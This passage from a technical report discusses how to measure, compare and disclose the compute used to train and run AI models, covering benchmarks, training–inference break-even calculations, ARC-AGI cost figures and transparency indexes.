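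For gpt-oss, MLCommons (2026) also checks that the average answer length is within 10% of the reference. This prevents a submitter from gaining speed by making the model write less, the problem Artificial Analysis found among providers. Submitters can also report power, which MLCommons defines as the entire system's average power, measured at the wall socket.

A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, tests a model through its API and shows how total output changes with the speed each user receives. MLCommons (2026) plots only the points submitters measured, without a smooth line between them, because the system may never have reached the speeds on that line. Version 1.0 was in use by November 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) published its results. For laptops and desktops, MLCommons' *MLPerf Client v2.0 Expands AI PC Benchmarking with Image Generation* (2026) describes a separate test that reports response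 time and output speed.

IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft on testing language models that run as network services, excludes both training performance and accuracy. A provider could therefore do well under this method by cutting answers short, so a result needs a separate accuracy score from the same setup.

### The September 2026 proposal for deployment reporting

MLPerf results come from organisations that choose to submit them, and most papers don't follow its rules. Singh and colleagues, who work at the computer maker Dell, found that papers use "latency" for anything from the time of one calculation to the full wait, including the queue. Some power figures cover only the accelerator and others the whole machine. Their paper, from September 2026, proposes a minimum standard for any published test:

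- average power of the whole platform over at least 60 seconds of continuous use
- mean latency and the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, from at least 1,000 runs after a warm-up
- energy per inference, calculated as average power × average latency, with both numbers shown
- time taken to compile the model for the hardware
- GPU model, software versions, numerical precision and batch size (how many inputs the system processes together)

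The percentiles matter because an average can hide long waits. If 98 requests take one second and two take 60, the mean is 2.2 seconds and the median is one, but the 99th percentile is 60. Sustained power matters because chips can slow down as they heat up, which a short test may miss.

The energy formula works only when a system handles one request at a time. On a server handling 100 requests at once, it would count the whole machine's power for each request and overstate the energy per request by a factor of 100. Dividing power by the number of requests completed per second avoids this.

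The method of calculating energy per image can reverse a ranking. By the proposal's formula, ResNet-152 on the Jetson used 0.201 joules per image with PyTorch and 0.065 with TensorRT. At full load, PyTorch processed 932 images per second and TensorRT 652. If each framework's power draw stayed the same, PyTorch would have used 0.023 joules per image and TensorRT 0.043.

The proposal also has no field for accuracy, although the paper warns against comparing speeds without it. Reports on language models need further fields for the reasoning level and the number of tokens, because one "inference" could be a 200-token reply or 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each.

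### What a usable description contains

The description should separate the hardware a model needs from the hardware a test used. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists eight B200s for its reference copy of gpt-oss-120b, although the model fits on one 80 GB GPU. The methodology also gives the software versions, precision and launch settings, so another tester could set up the same system. The examples in the table below come from several tests of gpt-oss-120b and from the calculations above, but a real report should take them all from one setup.

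| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version, total and active parameters | gpt-oss-120b, 116.8 billion total, 5.1 billion active |
| Precision | number format of the parameters and the cache | MXFP4 for the experts, 16-bit for the rest and the cache |
| Memory | size when loaded, and growth with the text | 65 GB, plus 37 kilobytes per token |
| Hardware needed | smallest setup that can load the model | one 80 GB GPU |
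| Hardware used | type and number of chips in the reported test | eight B200s |
| Software | serving program and version | SGLang 0.5.13.post1, CUDA 13.0 |
| Settings | reasoning level, token limits and tools | high reasoning, 131,072-token limit, no tools |
| Speed under load | simultaneous requests, output speed per user and latency percentiles | 8 requests at 95 output tokens per second each |
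| Work per task | tokens read and written, and all attempts, including discarded ones | one attempt of 20,000 tokens, about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Failures | share of requests that failed, and how they affected the score | three retries, then marked wrong |
| Energy | average power of the whole system and tasks completed per hour | watts at the wall socket, divided by tasks per second |

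## Comparing systems that differ in both training and running

One system may take less computation to train and another less to run, so even with good figures for both, a reader may be unable to tell which needs less overall. The European Commission's worked examples include such a pair, Model A and Model C. Both are language models, so their training compute is 6PD and their inference compute per token is 2P, leaving out attention.

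| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.8 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 3.3 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Training compute | 7.5 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Inference compute per token | 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP |

Model C took 1.7 times as much compute to train as Model A, but Model A uses 6.3 times as much per token at inference. Ranking them by training compute therefore reverses the order given by inference compute per token.

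### The break-even point

Which model takes less overall depends on how much people use it:

total compute = training compute + number of uses × compute per use

The totals are equal when Model C's savings in use have made up for its extra training. Counting each token as one use, that happens after:

(1.296 × 10²³ − 0.752 × 10²³) ÷ (7.6 × 10⁹ − 1.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.5 × 10¹² tokens

Model A takes less total computation than Model C up to about 8.5 trillion tokens, and more beyond that. A service that handled a million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would take 23 years to reach that total, while a service that handled a billion a day would take eight and a half days.

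This calculation assumes that the two models process the same number of tokens for each answer. If Model A needs 1,000 tokens for an answer and Model C needs 3,000, the break-even point moves from 8.5 billion answers to 13.6 billion. If Model C needs more than 6.3 times as many tokens as Model A, there is no break-even point. The calculation doesn't assume that the models are equally able, and the Commission gives no test scores for them.

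The break-even point also changes if the comparison is in chip-hours. When a chip generates text, its speed is limited by how fast it can read memory, so an operation often takes longer in use than in training. In Signal65's test with a single request, gpt-oss-120b ran at about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 1/200 of the speed each of Meta's chips reached when training Llama 3.1 405B. Serving many users at once narrows the gap. If Models A and C trained at 40% of peak speed and ran at 4%, they would break even in chip-hours after 850 billion tokens, a tenth of the break-even point in FLOP.

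The same formula works for emissions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) applies it to BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Training caused 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including the manufacture of the equipment, and each request caused at least 368 milligrams. About 137 million requests would match the training emissions, which would take a little over three hours at a billion requests a day. BLOOM was lightly used during the study that other writers had cited as evidence that training outweighs inference.

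### Exchanging training for inference

Training and inference compute used to be more closely linked. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found that the compute for a single inference was usually close to the square root of the training compute. This is roughly what we would expect if developers increase parameters (P) and training tokens (D) in proportion, because training compute (6PD) then grows with the square of P, while inference compute (2P per token) grows linearly with P.

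The rule fails for small models trained on a lot of text. Dividing the square root of 6PD by 2P gives √(1.5 × D/P), so the error depends only on training tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget, and at that ratio the rule's estimate is too high by a factor of 5.5. The factor is 36 for Model A, which has about 870 tokens per parameter, and 300 for Model C, which has 60,000.

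Developers train small models for so long so that they can match larger models while being cheaper to run. In the Chinchilla study's formula, a model's prediction error is E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Reducing the number of parameters raises the second term, and training on more text lowers the third to compensate. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that about 16 times as much training compute can reduce inference compute by a factor of five. They stop there because any further saving would require too much extra training compute. If the model is made small enough, the first two terms alone exceed the target error, and more text cannot compensate.

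Pruning also adds training computation to reduce inference computation. The developer trains a model, sets the smallest 20% of its parameters to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. After about ten rounds, only a tenth of the parameters remain, and training has taken 4.5 times as much computation as training the full model once. Inference takes less computation only if the chips and software can skip the zeros.

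Other methods instead use more inference to make up for less training. A game-playing program can search more positions, and a language model can reason at greater length or make more attempts. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts include at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 do so 95% of the time. But extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct answer. Tests can do this for computer programs and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs, but essays have no such check.

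Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates therefore vary with the type of task:

| Type of task | Increase in compute per inference | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts, such as code and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

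For most tasks, they also expect that 10 to 100 times as much training could cut compute per inference at least tenfold. These are rules of thumb from 2023, before reasoning models, and the evidence came from several fields. The pruning results were for image models and the search results for the board game Hex. In Hex, the trade-off depended on skill. Weak programs could replace a tenfold increase in training with about 40 times as much search, but close to perfect play the trade-off disappeared. Combining methods usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because they often improve the model in the same way.

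In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord states the estimate for ordinary tasks the other way around, writing that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.

Putting these rates into the formula for total compute shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose a small model takes a tenth of a large model's training compute but 10 times as much compute per task. The small model takes less compute in total only if the large model would use less than 10% of its training compute on inference for the same tasks. If the small model needs 100 times as much per task, the limit is about 1%. A popular service easily exceeds either limit, so its developer has good reason to use more compute for training and less per task. For a few hard problems, a smaller model with heavy inference takes less compute in total.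 Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expect developers to offer the public models that need little compute to run, and to keep more capable, inference-heavy versions for internal use or a few customers.

### The MIRI fellowship analysis

By 2026, there were enough public test results from reasoning models to look for the exchange rate in them. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) did so in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* to find out whether extra inference could undermine legal limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

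The analysis combined test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference (about 25 times) for a tenfold reduction in training compute, and as consistent with the 2023 estimate.

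The agreement with the earlier estimate is weaker than it looks. The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, but Villalobos and Atkinson estimated compute rather than tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer active parameters, so it uses less compute per token. If developers had scaled parameters and training text equally, the smaller model would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters, and its inference compute would be only about 4.5 times as high as the larger model's.

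In every release period, scores rose more slowly as models wrote more tokens, and eventually stopped rising. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off, but there was no consistent trend in how much they gained from writing more tokens.

Comparing two related models avoids some of the differences between developers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took nine times as much training compute. It scored higher on every benchmark, but it did not always gain more from extra reasoning. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but less than the smaller one on tau2-bench, which tests models as customer service agents. The larger model tended to benefit more on harder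 benchmarks.

Ruiloba Portilla describes these gains as per additional token, but the method measures them per tenfold increase in tokens. Each gain is the difference between only two results, one at low and one at high reasoning effort, so an unusual score on either would change the ratio considerably.

The main weakness of the larger dataset is that nobody varied training and inference while keeping everything else the same. The models differ in age, training data and post-training, and a recent small model may do well because of better methods rather than because it generates more text. The exchange rate of 1.4 comes from one score level on one benchmark. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and even the figures for open-weight models are uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for gpt-oss-120b is 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the total calculated from its reported GPU-hours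 at 30% utilisation. The benchmarks are mostly in science and mathematics, and the analysis did not cover repeated attempts, the method with the largest savings in the 2023 estimates.

### OpenAI's o3 preview on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 gave many people their first clear example of raising a score by using more compute at inference. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of this reasoning model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a transformation rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same benchmark.

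ARC Prize ran o3 at OpenAI's direction with two budgets, 6 and 1,024 attempts per puzzle. The scores and token counts below come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the costs use ARC Prize's most recent price of $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private puzzles.

| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
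| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the semi-private puzzles, using 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 11.8 percentage points. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens with either budget, so the extra tokens went into more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 to solve each puzzle.

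The result is much less informative about training. OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from training on the puzzles. No one can calculate how much of the improvement over GPT-4o came from more training and how much from more inference. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview.

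The dollar figures also changed after the test, although the computation did not. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes the original cost of the smaller run on the public puzzles as $6,677, or $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize repriced the runs using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised the cost of this run to $66,772. In December 2025, it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. It appears to have missed this run, which should now be listed at about $8,900 but is still listed at $66,772.

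ARC-AGI-1 has since become too easy to separate the best models. By November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* had scored 98.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with interactive games.

### Cost per task without a training figure

After the o3 test, ARC Prize began requiring reported results to include efficiency, measured at first by cost. Other evaluators now commonly report cost per task too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Neither result includes a figure for training compute.

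A customer choosing a service may not need the missing training figure, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much computation an ability takes, because a developer can lower the running cost per task by training for longer. As with GraphCast's forecasts, training's share of the total cost depends on the number of uses: a $1 billion training run adds 10 cents to each of 10 billion tasks, but $1,000 to each of a million. A price of $3 per task could therefore be nearly the whole cost or a tiny part of it.

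Competitions can fix the hardware for running a system without restricting how it was trained. In ARC Prize's contest on ARC-AGI-2, each entry runs offline on four Nvidia L4 GPUs for at most 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that, at 490 tokens per second, these GPUs can generate about 21 million tokens with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. That is 62,000 tokens for each of roughly 340 test grids, enough for one long attempt at each grid but not two. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The scoring run takes at most 48 GPU-hours, but entrants can start from a model whose training took far more.

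Some systems are small enough to report the compute for both training and answering. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public puzzles. Training it from scratch and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one H100. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $8 for all 400 puzzles, or 2 cents each with training included. A faster version took 17 minutes and scored about 44%. The total would be more useful if Cognizant had separated training from answering, since someone with a new puzzle would need to know whether the model has to train again. The model also only solves these puzzles, so its cost can't be compared directly with a general-purpose model's.

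### Dollars, tokens and FLOP

Dollars are the easiest unit for readers to use, and they can combine training, inference, staff and hardware in one total. But a price includes the seller's profit or loss, and it can change suddenly. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a small puzzle-solving system that cost about one eleventh as much per ARC-AGI-1 task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting. This comparison uses Luna's price after OpenAI cut it by 80% on July 30, 2026. At the old price, the system would have cost about one fifty-fifth as much as Luna.

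Prices also fall quickly as hardware and models improve. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' main index falls by a factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very unstable: a different way of averaging gives 32,000, or 27 if one outlying score level is excluded. Even at a factor of 27, a year-old price would be a poor guide to current costs, so a reported price should include its date.

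Token counts don't change with price, which is why the o3 costs can be recalculated years later. They work well for comparing two runs of the same model but can be misleading across models, because a token takes 6.3 times as much computation in Model A as in Model C. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may be 900 tokens for one model and 1,100 for another.

FLOP is the best unit for comparing amounts of computation, and the only one of the three that lets readers add training and inference together without using a price. Calculating FLOP for inference requires the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely publish. A FLOP count also omits the time chips spend moving data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that compares inference chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as FLOP/s. Readers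 can convert between all three units if a report gives the number of tokens, the active parameters, the chip type, and the price with its date.

### Scores at several budgets

A single score with a single cost can hide most of what a reader needs to know. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes results for Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-1 at four levels of reasoning effort:

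| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | $0.07 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | $0.26 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | $2.58 |

Someone who saw only the last row would think a score above 90% costs $2.33 per task, when $0.91 is enough. A rival model that scored 91% at $1.50 would look cheaper than Opus 4.8 next to that row, but it would score lower and cost more than Opus at medium effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* avoids this by plotting score against cost and connecting each model's points.

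The curve need not rise with cost. When GPT-6 Astra played the games in ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning effort often lowered the total cost because the model finished in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Both runs used the standard test software, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817 at high effort. The effort setting is therefore a poor substitute for a measured budget, and results from different test software belong on separate curves.

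### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Plot each system's score against its inference budget, with at least three or four budgets. Compare scores at the same budget, or budgets at the same score.

2. Give training compute separately for each system, and count the same things for both. This includes any model that a developer started from. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* gives the example of VibeThinker, a small coding and mathematics model whose final training cost $7,800. The earlier models it builds on cost an estimated $435,000, so the final stage was less than 2% of the total.

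3. Match training where possible, and describe the difference where it isn't. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for its small model and acknowledges that a rival called URM reached 16.0%. URM used twice as many network blocks and twice as many passes through the training data. If the blocks are of similar size, that is about four times as much training compute, so the scores alone can't show which design is better.

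4. Count everything a system does to produce its answer. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. But *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 10 of those percentage points to running the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. The number of parameters says nothing about that work.

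5. State the settings and the test software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each move, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which kept it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts different general-purpose settings for different developers, provided that they report the settings and cost clearly. Software built specifically for the benchmark remains off limits.

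6. Call one system more efficient overall only if it reaches the same score with less training compute and less inference compute. If it needs less of one and more of the other, give the number of uses at which the totals are equal, and say how many uses are realistic.

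## What research venues and transparency indexes ask for, and what gets disclosed

A fair comparison needs separate figures for training a model and running it, but most voluntary reporting standards cover only training or don't distinguish the two. The main exception is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI companies on how much they disclose.

### What each standard covers

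One of the earliest proposals came from language research, in Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). The paper recommended that anyone who publishes a model for others to retrain report the training time, the computing resources and how much the results depend on hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). It also called for a hardware-independent measure of training, such as the number of operations needed to finish it.

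"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" reports that developing one NLP model took 4,789 training jobs over about six months, or 239,942 GPU-hours. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, about one two-thousandth of that, so a figure for one training run can leave out nearly all the compute used in development. The paper's recommendations don't cover the compute used to run a finished model.

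NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist. Question 8 is whether the paper gives enough information about processors, memory and running time for someone to reproduce each experiment. The guidelines also call for the compute used in each run, an estimated total, and a statement of whether the project used more compute than the paper reports, for example in failed experiments. An "experiment" can be a training run, a test of a finished model or both, so authors can answer "Yes" without reporting training and testing compute separately.

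They can also answer "Yes" without giving a number of operations. *Please Report Your Compute* notes that NeurIPS doesn't strictly enforce compute reporting and usually requires only the hardware and training setup. The article recommends reporting the FLOP of the final training run, along with the number format. It calls including earlier experiments more rigorous but harder, and rejects training time and hardware as a substitute for FLOP. A paper should still give the hours so that readers can check the total. The article makes no recommendation about inference.

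In 2026 the computer vision conference CVPR made a compute form mandatory for every submission. According to CVPR's guidelines, authors only have to describe their hardware and sign off the form. Two other parts are optional. One covers the compute needed to reproduce the main result, but it combines training the final model with evaluating it. The other covers all the compute used in development. CVPR clarified before the deadline that authors who can't or don't want to report anything can give a reason instead, so a paper can meet the requirement without disclosing any amount of compute.

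CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE should work with large companies to develop a general accounting standard for compute. It points out that investors can compare companies' financial accounts because they follow shared rules, while each large company tracks compute in its own way. CSET mentions training and inference together as sources of environmental impact but doesn't propose separate entries for them. A compute standard could separate training from inference, just as financial accounts separate the cost of building a factory from the cost of operating it.

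*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates training compute from inference hardware. It scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Nine cover the compute used to build the model: the amount in the final run, the amount including research, the duration, the hardware, the provider, the energy, the carbon emissions, the water, and how the company divides compute among its teams. Another, "benchmarked inference", covers the compute and time needed to run the model on a stated task with stated hardware. Other indicators cover the number format in which customers receive the model, any models it was derived from, and how much people use it.

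| Standard | Training | Running | Separate figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues, 2019 | Time, resources and sensitivity to settings | Not covered | Training only |
| NeurIPS checklist | Hardware, memory, time and compute for each experiment | Only as part of an experiment | No |
| *Please Report Your Compute*, 2023 | FLOP of the final run | Not covered | Training only |
| CVPR form, 2026 | Hardware, with compute optional | Optional, combined with training | No |
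| CSET's proposal | Compute in general | Compute in general | Not specified |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Nine indicators | Compute and time for a stated task on stated hardware | Yes |

### Two answers to the NeurIPS question

Two papers from 2026 treat question 8 differently. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which compares how well seven kinds of neural network forecast the activity of brain cells in mice, answers "Yes" and refers readers to a table of each network's delay, memory use and output speed when running. It reports separately that each network took one to three hours to train on a single GPU in a shared research cluster. The full comparison took about 100 GPU-hours, and training one of the networks on larger sets of recordings took about 40 more.

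A reader can easily tell which figures are for training and which are for running. The training figures are still hard to convert to FLOP, because the cluster had a mixture of GPUs. Seven networks at up to three hours each would take at most 21 GPU-hours, so the reported 100 presumably includes repeated runs, but the checklist answer doesn't explain the difference.

Osband (2026) answered "No" in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, a Google DeepMind paper that introduces a way to save computation in reinforcement learning by skipping the backward pass for examples the model would learn little from. Osband explains that the paper doesn't report hardware types or times, and that every experiment was small enough to run on one CPU or GPU in minutes to hours.

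That explanation is enough for readers to judge whether they have the resources to repeat the work. The main comparison also counts forward and backward passes, which don't depend on the hardware. But the paper estimates that the method would need only a sixth of the usual computation on one task if a backward pass took four times as much computation as a forward pass. Osband acknowledges that this saving is modelled, not measured. Reporting the hardware and times for both methods would have shown how much of the saving remains on a real chip.

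### What companies disclose

The Transparency Index gives the clearest comparison of what large developers disclose about training and running their models. Its third edition, from 2025, covers 13 companies and the flagship model each had in May of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented that edition as current in October 2026.

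| Company | Compute indicators met, out of 9 | Benchmarked inference |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 4 | No |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 | No |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 | No |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 | No |

Companies averaged 26% on the compute indicators, but IBM and Writer account for most of that. The other 11 companies earned 12 of a possible 99 points, or 12%. Seven of those 12 points were for naming the compute provider, which is the easiest indicator to meet and doesn't show how much compute was used. Wan and colleagues also note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most training compute disclose the least.

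DeepSeek received points for the hardware and duration of its final run but not for the amount of compute, although a reader could estimate that amount from the other two. A developer can receive a point without publishing a number if it states that it lacks the information and names the company that has it, such as a cloud provider.

IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good hyperparameters, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Reporting only the final pre-training run would leave out about four-fifths of the estimated cost.

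Disclosure appears to have declined since 2024, but the scores are an imprecise measure of the change. The average across all indicators fell from 58 to 41 points, but the researchers also replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. For the same reason, the rise in the compute average from the 17% that Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* isn't good evidence of improvement. Regardless of the scoring, AI21 Labs disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but no figure for its new flagship in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

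### Evidence from larger samples

Researchers don't necessarily disclose more than companies. *Please Report Your Compute* examined the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS in 2021. None gave its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. The sample was small and unusual, and the test was strict, since a paper that gave its chips and hours would presumably have failed. Still, reviewers and award committees can't have considered the figure essential, since they selected papers that left it out.

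*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) studied 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. Disclosure of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, when developers published figures for 10% of that year's models. By early 2025, most new models came with no information that could be used to estimate their environmental impact. In May 2025, models without this information handled 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

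The study has a middle category for models whose impact outsiders can estimate because the developer published training compute or released the parameters. Training compute helps readers estimate the energy used to train a model, and the parameters let them measure the energy used to run it. Since either disclosure is enough to qualify, the category doesn't show which one is missing.

### Hugging Face's audit of 4,000 models

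In the largest survey of training hardware, Ríos and colleagues examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, as of early May 2026. Their software searched each model's card, and any linked paper and code repository, for terms associated with particular chipmakers. A strong match, such as CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, could be enough to identify the chipmaker. When the evidence was weaker, they used a language model to classify the hardware.

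The audit found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models. It found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models (41%).

Its biggest weakness is that many of the search terms could refer to running a model instead of training it. People use CUDA for both, so a model card that explains how to run a model on an Nvidia GPU could count as disclosing training hardware. The strong terms also include Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip, and OpenVINO, Intel's software for running trained models. Such mistakes inflate the measured disclosure rate, so the true share of models that don't disclose training hardware could be well above 40%.

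Other mistakes would have the opposite effect. The software didn't search company announcements, the only place some Chinese developers name their chips. It also didn't look for chips from Cerebras or SambaNova, although both companies have trained models on their own hardware. Ríos and colleagues give no error rate, so it's unclear which kind of mistake is more common. But they have published their code and data, and checking a few hundred models by hand would give a reasonable estimate.

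Even a correct match identifies only the chip's maker. A developer could pass the test by mentioning Nvidia once, without saying which chips it used, how many, or for how long. The share of popular models with enough information to calculate training compute must therefore be smaller than the share that passed. The list probably also includes many modified copies of the same few original models, so one developer's habits could affect dozens of entries.

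Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of closed models. They add that the share of developers who disclosed it themselves must be lower. The 38% figure isn't directly comparable with the audit's, because the database covers notable models, the audit covers popular downloads, and the two groups collected their information differently.

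Ríos and colleagues describe inference hardware as just as opaque, but their audit didn't measure how often developers disclose it. They recommend that developers document both training and inference hardware for every model. The serving setup affects speed and scores, which is a good reason to do so even when a model's training is well documented.

### Objections and replies

Companies often object that compute figures are trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their heavy investment in compute as a competitive advantage. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies compete while listing their ingredients, and drug companies while disclosing side effects. IBM and Writer publish these figures and remain in business, though neither is competing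 to train the largest models.

The objection is stronger for some figures than for others. Training compute depends on both parameters and tokens, so the total alone reveals neither the model's size nor the amount of data. But inference compute per token reveals the number of active parameters. A developer that wants to protect its design could publish training compute to one significant figure and report energy per task instead of inference compute. This would be less useful than the full figures but much more useful than disclosing nothing.

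Small research groups may worry about the extra work. CVPR estimates that the required parts of its form take about five minutes and the main optional part another 10 to 15. Authors can estimate their compute from cloud bills or by multiplying the number of GPUs by the training time. Reporting is harder for authors who learn about the requirement after finishing their experiments. CVPR issued its clarification partly because some had little time left to find their records. *Please Report Your Compute* suggests that developers of training software make it count compute automatically, which would help small groups the most.

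A published number can also seem more exact or more general than it is. Strubell and colleagues estimated carbon emissions of 192 pounds for training a translation model once, and 626,155 pounds for an automated search through many possible designs. Journalists turned the second figure into a claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes.

But withholding figures doesn't prevent such mistakes, because people guess instead. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53% repeated a claim that a request takes 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The claim combines Google's 2009 figure for a search with a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI. A figure from OpenAI would have been more reliable, even with a wide margin of error. The five-cars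 story suggests that such a figure also needs a label stating what it covers, preferably in the same sentence or table row.

A final concern is that reviewers will favour papers with large budgets, or hold the expense against them. CVPR keeps the forms from reviewers and area chairs, and its organisers may test whether papers from groups with more compute receive better scores. Withholding them protects authors, but it also means reviewers can't use the forms to judge whether a better result came from a better method or from more computation. In an example from Strubell and colleagues, a search for a better translation model raised the score on a standard test by 0.1 points and cost about $150,000. A reviewer who sees only the score favours the larger budget without knowing it. Conferences could avoid both problems by publishing the compute figures with accepted papers after the decisions.

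### A specimen statement

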